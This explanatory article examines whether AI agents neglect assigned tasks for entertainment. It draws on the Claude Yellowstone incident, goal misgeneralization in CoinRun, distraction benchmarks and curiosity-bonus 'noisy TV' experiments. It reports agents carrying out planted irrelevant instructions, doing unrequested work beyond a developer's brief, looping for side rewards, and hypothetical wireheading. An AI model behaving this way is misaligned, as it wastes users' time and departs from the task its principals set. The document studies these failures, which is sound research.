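# Whether a general AI would be distracted from its tasks by games and entertainment

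## What the question asks and what counts as distraction

An AI agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Companies give agents long tasks to do on their own, such as repairing software or operating an office computer. The question of distraction is whether an agent would neglect its work for games, puzzles, films or other entertainment, particularly if it were a general AI, able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. People often neglect work this way. Some of their reasons have counterparts in machines, since engineers build agents that seek reward and agents that seek novelty, but this does not mean that machines would behave the same way.

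In a widely shared incident from October 2024, Anthropic was recording demonstrations for the launch of a version of its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that could operate a computer by viewing screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and began to look through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. Landymore's *Claude AI Gets Bored During Coding Demonstration* described this as procrastination and slacking on the job, but warned that it is dangerous to anthropomorphise such models. A viewer quoted in Windows Central's *Anthropic shares hilarious demo of Claude AI ditching a coding prompt* said that "Claude has ADHD". In The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalled that early agents "sometimes"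 broke off from a problem to look at pictures of national parks or Shiba Inu dogs. Clark said that nobody had programmed this in and that the system seemed to be "just amusing itself".

The recording shows an agent with a coding task opening a search engine and looking at landscapes. Boredom and amusement are possible explanations, but more mundane ones fit the recording equally well. In another demonstration, Claude clicked a button that stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage, and nobody inferred a motive from that. Anthropic counted both episodes as errors. Claude made many errors at the time, scoring 14.9% on OSWorld, a collection of computer tasks on which people score 70 to 75%. A system that fails more than four in five tasks makes many stray moves, and people share the few that look like leisure.

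Claude's training is further, though weak, evidence. Anthropic had taught Claude to use computers on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, so that stage cannot have rewarded browsing for photographs. Claude may still have picked up some attraction to scenery from the text and images in its earlier training.

### Agents, rewards and goals

Much of the argument about distraction comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. In the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, such an agent observes at each step the state of its environment and a reward, then acts. The reward is just a number. The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

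$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Suppose an agent can get either a reward of 1 from a puzzle now or a reward of 10 for finished work thirty steps later, but not both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the finished work is worth $10 \times 0.9^{30}$, about 0.4, so the agent chooses the puzzle. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the work is worth about 7.4, so the agent chooses the work. The first agent would look like a procrastinator, though it differs from the second only in its discount factor.

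An agent's task, reward and goal are easy to confuse. The task is what the people who deploy the agent have asked it to do. The reward is what the designers used to train it, and it may match the task well or badly. The goal, if the trained system has one, is what its behaviour aims at, and this can differ from the task even when the reward matched it well.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the far right of the training levels, against a wall. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. The agent was still competent at the game, since the experimenters counted separately the runs in which it died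 or got stuck. It had learned to reach the right-hand wall, which in training had also meant getting the coin. The effect depends on how uniform the training is. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that when the training coins were scattered over just the rightmost fifth of the level, agents learned to go for the coin wherever it was.

Training shapes a language model and then stops, and in ordinary use the model usually receives no reward. If Claude was pursuing anything at Yellowstone, it was something training had left in it, not a running total of points.

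### A definition and some hard cases

Here, an agent counts as distracted when it has a task it is able to do but spends effort on something that does not serve that task.

The condition about ability does the most work, because from outside, an agent that cannot do its task often looks like one that is not trying. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, make this a central objection to judging goals by behaviour alone. A way round it comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as an agent's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

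$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_{\text{agent}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}{E[R_{\text{best}}] - E[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where $E[R]$ is the expected total reward on the task. The three subscripts stand for the agent itself, for a policy that picks actions at random, and for the best that an agent with the same abilities could do by using them fully. If random play yields 12, full use of the agent's abilities would yield 20 and the agent gets 16, the score is 0.5. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1.

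Everitt and colleagues estimated the best an agent could do by testing each skill separately. One task was to build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. Models that measured a block many times when asked only for its height took fewer measurements when they had to build the tower. Most of the models, all from 2025 or earlier, fell short of a full score. This is slackness rather than distraction, because an agent that stops early withholds effort instead of spending it on something else.

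Effort spent elsewhere can be counted too. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, took 89 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line, removed a necessary piece of information from each instruction, and hid it in a file or program output that the agent would come across. Beside it they put an irrelevant instruction, for example to create a marker file. Their distraction resistance is

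$$R = 1 - \Pr(\text{agent carries out the irrelevant instruction} \mid \text{agent has seen it})$$

GPT-5.5 scored 27% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94%, although they were about equally good at the original tasks. The agents often did the irrelevant thing and still finished the work, so success rates alone don't measure distraction.

A distraction does not have to be entertaining. Saccone and Garikapati (2026), in *Agent Distraction*, traced how coding agents at Google responded to old notes about fixing bugs, which programmers leave in code and forget. In 6% of encounters the agent took up the bug, and in 83% of those cases the developer had not asked for it. Sessions with such a detour took 70% more steps, after adjustment for the developer, the type of task and several other factors. About two-fifths of the unrequested detours pursued bug reports that someone had already closed. Over half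 concerned bugs that were still open, and working on those may have helped the company, but it was still a distraction because the task is what the developer asked for.

It is harder to say whether a break that helps later work counts as a distraction. People come back from a walk with a solution, and one could imagine an agent doing the same. The definition depends on whether the activity serves the task, so the way to decide is to compare runs with the break and runs without it. Arghal and colleagues show how the same act can serve the task in one setting and be a distraction in another. Their agent, a language model, had to cross a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and got through in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards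 the key.

In another test, a grid had two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67% of runs. Doing so took no extra steps, so the choice shows a bias but not distraction.

Practice counts as work if the skill carries over. An agent still in training might learn something from chess that it later uses in planning. This justification is weaker for a language model in ordinary use, because its parameters stay fixed and it keeps nothing from the game except what remains in its working text or notes. Playing a game is also work when the game is itself the task, and the agent could then be distracted from the game by something else. An agent can be distracted only if it has a task. This excludes the agents on a virtual island in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), which otherwise sound like an ideal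 case. Their behaviour belongs with theories of play.

Confusion is the hardest case to classify. An agent that misreads its instructions and does the wrong job is still working on the task as it understands it, and if that counted as distraction, so would every mistake. A workable test is whether the agent had shown, earlier in the same run, that it understood what to do. The CoinRun agent never had, and it ran past the coin because it had learned the wrong goal, not because its attention lapsed.

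### Five possible causes

Suppose an agent meets the definition of distraction because it can do its task and has started, but is now looking at bison instead. At least five mechanisms could have caused this, and they would call for different remedies.

One cause of distraction is a curiosity bonus, an extra reward that designers add in training for encountering something new, surprising or learnable. It helps an agent explore, but it can also keep the agent watching any source of endless novelty, such as a television showing random images. An agent distracted for this reason responds to novelty regardless of subject. It should lose interest if the same photograph keeps appearing, but stay if unfamiliar tax forms replace the photographs.

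An agent can also be distracted by side rewards, when the designers' score gives points for something along the way and the agent collects those points instead of finishing the task. In one boat-racing game, an agent circled for points rather than completing the race. Unlike an agent drawn by novelty, such an agent will repeat the same loop long after it has stopped being new. Retraining it without those points should end the behaviour, but removing a curiosity bonus should make no difference.

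An agent might also pursue the reward signal itself, which researchers call wireheading. It would then play a game only to increase its reward. If the experimenter gave it a file where it could write its own reward, it should drop the game as readily as it dropped the task. If the experimenter instead disconnected the game from the reward, it should stop playing once it found out. An agent that had only learned to play for points would tend to keep playing, at least until further training changed its habits.

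Clark's remark about a system amusing itself suggests a learned liking, meaning that training has left the agent attracted to certain content for its own sake, whether or not any reward now follows. This cause is the closest to what people mean when they say a machine got bored and went to look at pictures. If it is the right one, the agent should consistently choose the same subject, for example mountains over equally new and equally accessible pictures of car parks. It should also be willing to give something up to see them. Everitt and colleagues describe a test from human psychology in which each reward is the same size but takes more work than the last, and the point at which a person gives up measures how much they want it. One could run the same test with photographs by making each one take more steps to reach or by deducting something from the result of the task.

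Persistence alone, however, would be weak evidence that an agent likes something. Everitt and colleagues note that language models can get stuck repeating the same output, which can look like determination. Psychologists separate habit from goal-directed action by changing the value of the outcome, since a habit continues largely unchanged. An agent that likes certain photographs should therefore browse them less as it has to give up more to do so, and should be willing to give up more for them than for neutral ones.

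The last cause is losing track of the instructions, which may still be in the text the model reads at every step but no longer guide what it does next. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents in the middle of a task and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agents could ask what the task was. In a simulated online shop, GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 94.6% of responses. In a simulated household, it did so in 99.7% of responses when the situation suggested an obvious next move, and in 28.9% when a choice was still open. A page of photographs that links to more photographs also suggests an obvious next move. If this was the cause, one stray click could have led the model through a series of Yellowstone photographs without it having any interest in parks.

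The natural test is to remind the agent of its task. If it goes back to work and stays there, it had most likely lost track. When its developer objected to the extra work, one of the Google agents conceded that it had gone beyond its brief. But an agent with a mild liking for the distraction might also return to work when reminded, much as an employee closes a browser window when the manager walks past. A reminder can also fail when the agent has no such liking. After further training on household tasks, one of the models that Liu and colleagues tested correctly restated that it was to put two cellphones in a safe, and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The test is more informative if the agent must also give something up to return to the distraction. If an agent did so to go back to the photographs after being told to stop, and passed over other pictures on the way, its behavior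 would be hard to explain as losing track. Anthropic's account of the Yellowstone episode mentions neither a reminder nor a second run from the same screen.

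## Why agents rewarded for surprise get stuck in front of a television

Designers add a curiosity bonus because many tasks reward an agent too rarely for it to learn from those rewards alone. Reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that led to a reward, so if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, the agent has to reach the end by chance before it can learn to do so reliably, and that may never happen.

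Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, showed that a curiosity bonus can help an agent find a distant reward. Their agent had to find a vest in a nine-room maze built in the shooting game Doom, and the game gave it a reward of 1 for the vest and nothing before that. When the agents started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, one that explored by taking occasional random actions finished with a score of 0%, while one with a curiosity bonus scored 100%. When they started 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus learned to find the vest in about two-thirds of its training runs and the other agent in none.

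### How the bonus works

The bonus in these experiments comes from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which rewards the agent for failing to predict the result of its own action. The module predicts features of the next screen image rather than its individual pixels. These features, written $\phi(s_t)$, are a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from each image $s_t$. To teach the network which details to keep, the designers train it to infer which action the agent took between two successive images from their features. If the whole view has shifted left, the agent probably turned right. Details that don't help with this task, such as leaves moving in the wind, tend to drop out of the features.

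A second network, the forward model, takes the features of the current image and the agent's chosen action $a_t$, and predicts the features of the next image, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The agent then acts, the next image arrives, and the module compares the prediction with the result. The curiosity bonus is the squared distance between them, multiplied by a scaling factor $\eta$ and divided by two:

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

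Suppose there are only two features, and the model predicts (0.2, 0.5) but the result is (0.6, 0.2). The squared distance is $0.4^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.25$, so with $\eta = 1$ the agent receives a bonus of half that, 0.125.

The agent learns from the sum of the two rewards,

$$r_t = r^{\text{task}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{bonus}}_t$$

where $\beta$ is a weight that the designers choose. (Pathak and colleagues simply fold it into $\eta$.) The agent has no separate sense of duty that would make it treat the first term differently from the second. A point of bonus, once weighted, counts exactly as much as a point for the task.

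The forward model keeps training on whatever the agent sees, so its errors in familiar rooms shrink and the bonus there fades. This pushes the agent toward places it has not seen. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent in Super Mario Bros. with no reward except this bonus. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to kill or dodge enemies, presumably because dying kept it in parts of the level it could already predict.

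A fading bonus can also leave an agent with nothing to learn from. When the researchers trained the agent from the first level further on the third, it soon met an obstacle it could not pass. Because it had already learned to predict everything before the obstacle, the bonus dwindled, and the average distance it covered fell from 319 to 98. The researchers compared this to boredom.

### Why random input keeps paying

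The bonus fades only where the agent can learn to predict what comes next. Take a coin toss, with tails counted as 0 and heads as 1. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, and it is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is 0.25 on the first toss and still 0.25 on the millionth. In general, for a random quantity $X$ and a prediction $p$,

$$E\bigl[(X-p)^2\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(X) + \bigl(E[X]-p\bigr)^2$$

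Learning can reduce the second term to zero by moving the prediction to the average, but it cannot reduce the first term, the coin's variance. With several features, the variances add up. A television showing random images therefore gives a bonus that starts high, falls a little as the agent learns what the average picture looks like, and then stays level, while the bonus from the rest of the world keeps shrinking.

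The images need not be new to surprise the agent. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes a television with a limited number of channels and a remote control that switches to one of them at random. An agent that has seen every show on every channel will still guess the next channel wrong most of the time. Another common measure of surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. By this measure, if there are 30 equally likely channels, even a model that assigns the correct probabilities has a surprise of $\ln 30$, about 3.4, at every press.

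According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this weakness came to light in 1991, in the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's early work on rewarding agents for prediction errors. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near a noisy television an open problem.

Pathak and colleagues had also considered this problem and meant their features to prevent it. They argued that an agent predicting every pixel would stare at leaves in a breeze, whereas features trained to identify the agent's own actions should exclude the leaves. They tested this by covering 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw images did much worse.

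This defence fails when the agent has a remote control. Pressing a button changes the picture, so the picture helps the network predict which action the agent took. The features therefore retain information about the screen, even though the agent cannot predict what it will show next.

A more intelligent agent would escape some of these traps. Much of what looks random is only too complicated for the forward model, or depends on something out of view. A better model would learn to predict it, and the bonus would disappear. But even the most intelligent agent can't predict the toss of a fair coin. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) studied bonuses computed by a pretrained model that picks up the patterns in a sequence as it reads, as large language models do, and proved that a bonus for surprise still contains an offset that comes from noise alone. So whether a general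 AI would get stuck in front of the television depends on whether its designers reward raw surprise, and greater ability alone would not prevent it.

### The television against the exit

How large must the bonus be to keep an agent from its task? Suppose the agent is standing in front of a television in a maze. If it walks to the exit, it receives a task reward of 1 after 20 steps and the run ends. If it changes channels instead, it receives a weighted bonus of $b$ at every step, for ever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices are worth

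$$V_{\text{exit}} = 0.99^{20} \approx 0.82, \qquad V_{\text{TV}} = b\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1-0.99} = 100\,b$$

The television wins whenever $b$ is above about 0.008, less than a hundredth of the reward for getting out.

The agent also gains nothing by watching for a while and then leaving. After a thousand channel changes, the exit is still 20 steps away and worth 0.82, and the television is still worth $100b$, so whichever choice was better at the start is still better. A person watching television will eventually get tired or hungry, but nothing in this agent's reward changes with time.

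Making the agent more patient, by raising its discount factor, makes the problem worse. A higher discount factor favoured finished work over the puzzle in the earlier example, but the puzzle rewarded the agent only once, while the television rewards it at every step. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the value of the exit only from 0.82 to 0.98 but multiplies the value of the television by ten, so a bonus of 0.001 per step is enough to keep the agent watching.

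The distance to the exit also matters. If the exit were 350 steps away, like the vest in the hardest version of the Doom maze, it would be worth about 0.03 at a discount factor of 0.99, and a bonus of 0.0003 per step would be worth more. Designers add curiosity to help agents with tasks whose rewards are distant, but a television can most easily distract agents from those same tasks.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows about the exit, which makes the agent look less likely to get stuck. Early in training it has never been there, so only the surprises left in the other rooms can draw it away from the television. But the calculation also leaves out the bonus the agent may get from unfamiliar rooms on the way to the exit, which would give it more reason to leave.

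A designer could choose a weight small enough to keep $b$ below the threshold, but this would also shrink the bonus for unexplored rooms. The right value depends on how far away the exit is, which the designer may not know. Researchers who train language models with curiosity bonuses have mostly worried about bonuses that are too large. *CDE* (2025), which rewards a model for answers that are surprising to the model itself, caps the bonus at a set fraction of the task reward. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus spread over too many steps would invite "aimless exploration", and filters the bonus and scales it down. In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), which studies agents that combine vision and language, the prediction-error bonus instead faded too early, and the researchers added a mechanism to revive it.

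All these bonuses operate in training, so the sum above would not describe the choices of a language model in ordinary use.

### Experiments in which the agent had a task

Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They built a maze of nine rooms and started the agent in the room farthest from the goal. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The agent did not find the goal in any trial with this reward alone, but it typically learned to reach it every time when they added a curiosity bonus.

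The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They reported that learning slowed "drastically", and showed this with learning curves rather than a single figure. Given enough training, some of the agents still came to reach the goal consistently, so "watching for ever" overstates what happened. Harri Edwards, one of the researchers, told Quartz's *Give AI curiosity and it will watch TV forever* that agents could leave the television, but only when their surroundings seemed more interesting than the next thing on the screen. This is roughly what the calculation predicts, since an agent should leave once it has found something worth more than the television.

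This counts as distraction, since the agents could learn the task when there was no television. An agent without curiosity would have ignored the television, but it would never have found the goal.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) gives figures for the same kind of bonus in other mazes. Each time an agent reached a goal, it earned 10 points and restarted from somewhere else. In five variants of each maze, a "television" filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view and showed either pictures of animals or noise. In four of the variants the image changed when the agent took a special action, and in the fifth it changed by itself. The table gives average scores over 30 training runs, with the range across the five variants in the last column.

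| Maze and agent | No television | With television |
|---|---|---|
| Easier maze, task reward only | 27.0 | 8.5 to 11.6 |
| Easier maze, with curiosity bonus | 23.8 | 6.9 to 10.5 |
| Harder maze, task reward only | 8.6 | 6.1 to 8.7 |
| Harder maze, with curiosity bonus | 11.2 | 3.8 to 6.0 |

In the easier maze, the curious agent lost more than half its score when the television was on. The agent with no curiosity bonus lost just as much, even though it had nothing to gain from watching, so the flickering images over a quarter of the view probably just made the maze harder to learn. The harder maze, in which the agent never started in the same room as the goal, is better evidence that curiosity was to blame. There the agent without a bonus lost at most 29% of its score, while the curious agent lost between 46% and 66%. The curious agent scored higher than the agent without a bonus when there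 was no television, but lower in all five variants with one.

The curious agent also found an unplanned distraction in the same mazes. Its standard set of actions included firing a gadget that marks the walls, which was useless for finding the goal. In the harder mazes it fired until it ran out of ammunition, or in the paper's words, "learns to entertain itself". Savinov and Lillicrap explain that the marks are predictable in principle, but that predicting them seems to take more knowledge of physics than the agent had. A better forward model might therefore have stopped this habit, though it could not have removed the television's appeal. Despite the firing, the curious agent outscored the agent without a bonus by 11.2 to 8.6 in the harder maze, and by 2.7 to 1.5 in a version with doors.

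Burda and colleagues built this trap because they had seen none in their experiments on ordinary games. One soon turned up in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which points are rare and scattered over many rooms. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the game's score plus a bonus for prediction error. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, they had the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so an agent at the boundary between two rooms could not tell which room it would be in after its next step.

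The agent settled into going back and forth between two rooms. A routine precaution in the experiment had made a doorway a continuing source of surprise, like a television. The agent finished with an average score of 400, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus. In Venture, another game with rare rewards, the same sort of bonus raised the average score from 0 to 1,712, so its effect depended heavily on what the game contained.

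A curiosity bonus can do harm even without a source of noise when the task reward is plentiful. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) reports that in games that need little exploration, curious agents keep exploring when they could be collecting points, and do worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. The usual remedies change how the bonus is calculated, for example by rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error, or by using random network distillation, which replaces the forward model's prediction problem with a deterministic one.

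### Experiments in which curiosity was all there was

Burda and colleagues mostly studied agents without a task. They used 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot exercises, a two-player version of Pong, and two mazes, one of which had the television. In the main experiments, they withheld the score and even the signal that a game had ended from the agents, and used the score only to see what the agents had learned.

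The agents often played well anyway. Those using features learned as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. The Mario agent discovered 11 levels with a larger training set-up. The researchers suggest that game designers guide players towards success by placing new things along the way, so an agent seeking surprise will often follow the intended route. The agents sometimes did worse than random play in games where the score has little to do with novelty.

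One learning system controlled both paddles in Pong and received no reward for points, so the score meant nothing. Over time the rallies grew longer, until they exceeded what the emulator could handle and the colours on the screen began to change at random. The Next Web's *Researchers gave AI curiosity and it played video games all day* (2018) took this as proof that curious machines are "easily distracted", and wrote that the two players gave up their match to see how many volleys they could manage, but there was no match to give up.

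OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* adds that an agent playing Pong against the game's built-in opponent also tried to prolong the game instead of winning. This looks more like neglect, because Pong has a winner and the opponent was playing to win, but the agent was still not rewarded for winning. The long rallies show what the bonus encourages when no other reward competes with it. If a designer added a large bonus to the score in Pong, the agent might well prefer rallies to points.

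The report that agents killed themselves out of curiosity is less well supported. Quartz wrote that an agent would sometimes "die on purpose just to see the Game Over screen". But the paper describes agents that avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, running out of lives restored the original wall, so the agent tried to stay alive to keep seeing the more complicated patterns of a half-demolished one. Both accounts could be true of different games or stages of training, since a Game Over screen is surprising the first few times. Unlike a television, though, the screen looks the same every time, so the forward model should soon learn to predict it and the bonus should fade. Even an agent that died to see the screen would not have been neglecting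 a task, because it had none.

Curiosity without a task does not guarantee exploration. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* removed the goal from the easier maze and measured how much ground the agents covered. The agent that received the prediction-error bonus scored 72, while an agent that received no reward scored 191, because the first spent its time firing at walls. When the agents could no longer fire, the curious agent still scored only 87, while the unrewarded agent scored 217. The curious agent now seemed to linger near walls with varied textures, where a small turn changes the view the most.

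In Bowling, the same attraction to flickering images made an agent better at the game. According to OpenAI, the curious agent outplayed agents trained directly on a simplified version of the score, probably because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a way that is hard to predict. If gutter balls had set off the flashing instead, the agent would presumably have learned to bowl those.

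## Forms of curiosity that lose interest in noise

An agent given a bonus for surprise keeps receiving it from a television showing random images, because some of its prediction errors can never shrink. To fix this, the bonus can instead reward improvement in the agent's predictions, images the agent has rarely seen, places that take effort to reach, or only the part of an error that learning could remove.

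### Paying for improvement

Learning progress, the oldest remedy, appeared soon after the problem did. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, rewarded an agent for how fast it expected its predictions to become more reliable, where a design from 1990 had rewarded the errors themselves. In its simplest form the bonus is

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = e^{\text{old}}_t - e^{\text{new}}_t$$

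where $e^{\text{old}}_t$ and $e^{\text{new}}_t$ are the errors of the agent's model before and after its latest update. Schmidhuber (2010) lists the parts such an agent needs: a model of the world, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a reinforcement learner that chooses actions to get more of that reward.

An agent rewarded for improving its predictions eventually loses interest in a coin toss. If its model starts out predicting 0.9 for a fair coin, the average squared error is 0.41, of which 0.25 comes from the coin's variance and $0.4^2 = 0.16$ from the model's own mistake. As the prediction moves to 0.5, the error falls to 0.25 and stays there. The reward for improvement therefore totals 0.16 however long the agent watches, whereas a reward for surprise would average at least 0.25 per toss. A familiar room offers no reward for improvement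 either, because the model's error there is already close to zero. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) writes that babies and scientists likewise lose interest both in what they can predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable.

In the maze with an exit 20 steps away, a constant bonus of 0.05 was worth 5 and the exit only 0.82, so the agent never left. Now let the bonus start at 0.05 and shrink by a tenth with each step, as the agent learns what there is to learn about the television. One more step of watching delays the exit by one step, which costs 1% of its value. The agent should stay as long as

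$$0.05 \times 0.9^{k} > 0.01 \times 0.99^{20} \approx 0.0082$$

where $k$ is the number of steps it has already watched. This holds up to $k = 17$, so the agent watches for 18 steps and then walks to the exit. A starting bonus ten times as large would keep it for only 22 steps more. The agent is still distracted, but the detour costs it about a sixth of the exit's value instead of all of it.

The improvement is hard to measure. The obvious way is to keep a copy of the old model and run both models on everything the agent sees. In 2018, Burda and colleagues judged that methods that measure improvement need too much computation to scale easily.

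Learning Progress Monitoring, the method that *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposed in 2025, replaces the old copy with a second network that estimates how wrong the old model would have been:

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \log \mathrm{MSE}_t$$

Here $\mathrm{MSE}_t$ is the current model's mean squared error on the latest image, and $g(o_t, a_t)$ is the second network's estimate of the logarithm of the previous model's error, given what the agent saw and did. If the previous model's error is estimated at 0.04 and the current model's is 0.02, the bonus is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. In front of a television the two terms are about equal, so a single image may give a small positive or negative bonus, but the average is close to zero.

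The paper proves, under assumptions about the noise, that this bonus is at least a fixed multiple of the information the model has gained, and that it is zero if the model has learned nothing. The paper calls the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't establish that, since a larger bonus need not mean that the model learned more.

The first test used pairs of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to the same 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The bonus for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps. Another method, which estimates randomness and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and gave larger bonuses to the random pairs until then. A method that rewards images for differing from those in memory gave larger bonuses to the random pairs throughout the test.

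The second test was a three-room maze with 2,176 positions and no task reward. Agents with the new bonus visited an average of 1,434 positions when one wall showed flickering noise, and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Both averages were the highest of any method tested. In the maze without noise, the memory-based method did slightly better, with 1,276 against about 1,269 (calculated from the paper's average over the three mazes). The new method explored more with a noisy wall than without one. The noise is unlikely to have helped, and each average comes from only ten runs, so differences of this size may be partly due to chance.

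The third test gave the agents the task of scoring points in Atari games and added idle actions that replaced the next image with a random photograph. The new method lost 3.9% of its score in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and gained 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that had been best at Space Invaders without the photographs lost its entire score. This is the most direct evidence that a bonus for learning progress can keep an agent at its task when a source of noise is available.

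### Paying for what is unfamiliar

Random network distillation avoids the problem by no longer asking the agent to predict the future. The designers take a neural network with random parameters and freeze it. This target network, $f$, turns every image into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular but are always the same for the same image. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has seen, and the bonus is its error:

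$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = \bigl\lVert \hat f(o_{t+1}) - f(o_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

An agent tossing a coin only has to give the right numbers for the side it sees, which it can learn after a few tosses. It doesn't have to predict how the coin will land.

Burda and colleagues distinguish four causes of prediction error: the model has seen too few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks information or is too simple, or training has failed to find the best version of the model. Only errors from the first cause are a good sign of novelty. Random network distillation removes the second and third causes, because the target network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, and the designers can choose a target that the predicting network is able to imitate.

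In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus averaged 8,152, compared with 400 with the prediction-error bonus and an average human score of 4,753. In Private Eye it scored 8,666, compared with 33 with the prediction-error bonus and 105 with no bonus. The bonus did not help in every game with rare rewards. In Pitfall! none of the agents scored any points, and in Solaris the agent without a bonus did slightly better.

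Such an agent soon becomes familiar with a television that has a few channels, even if their order stays random, but not with one that always has another new picture. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) gave agents in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders an extra action that replaced the next frame with photographs from a large collection. Random network distillation did well in both games without the photographs but was vulnerable to them.

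In Montezuma's Revenge, once an agent trained with this method had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stayed interesting to the agent because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in its experience. This behavior looks much like play, but it is doubtful that it counts as distraction, since the agent had no points left that it could reliably get.

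### Paying for effort

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* defines novelty by how many steps it takes to reach something. The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations from the current run. A network compares the present view with each of them and estimates whether the agent could get from one to the other within a few actions. The bonus is

$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = \alpha\,(\beta - C)$$

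where $C$ is close to 1 if the present view is within easy reach of something in memory and close to 0 if it is not. In the main mazes $\alpha$ was 0.03 and $\beta$ was 0.5, so a view with $C = 0.1$ earned 0.012 and one with $C = 0.9$ cost 0.012. The agent adds a view to memory only if it is novel enough. If it stored every view, the next one would always be a step away from something in memory and would never earn a bonus.

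Changing the channel takes one action, so the new picture is only one step from the old one and the agent should get no bonus for it. The same goes for firing at a wall. Savinov and Lillicrap point out that the bonus even penalises running in circles, because after the first lap everything the agent sees is already in memory.

In a maze with no goal, this agent scored 475 for the ground it covered, about two and a half times the score of an unrewarded agent. The results of the television tests were less clear. The table gives the results for the harder maze. The agent in the last row earned a bonus for each new part of the maze it entered, which the experimenters calculated from its true position.

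| Bonus | No television | With television | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 to 6.0 | 46 to 66% |
| Reachability, comparison network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 7.4 to 13.8 | 44 to 70% |
| Reachability, comparison network trained alongside the agent | 40.5 | 12.5 to 26.0 | 36 to 69% |
| True position | 54.3 | 35.4 to 36.3 | 33 to 35% |

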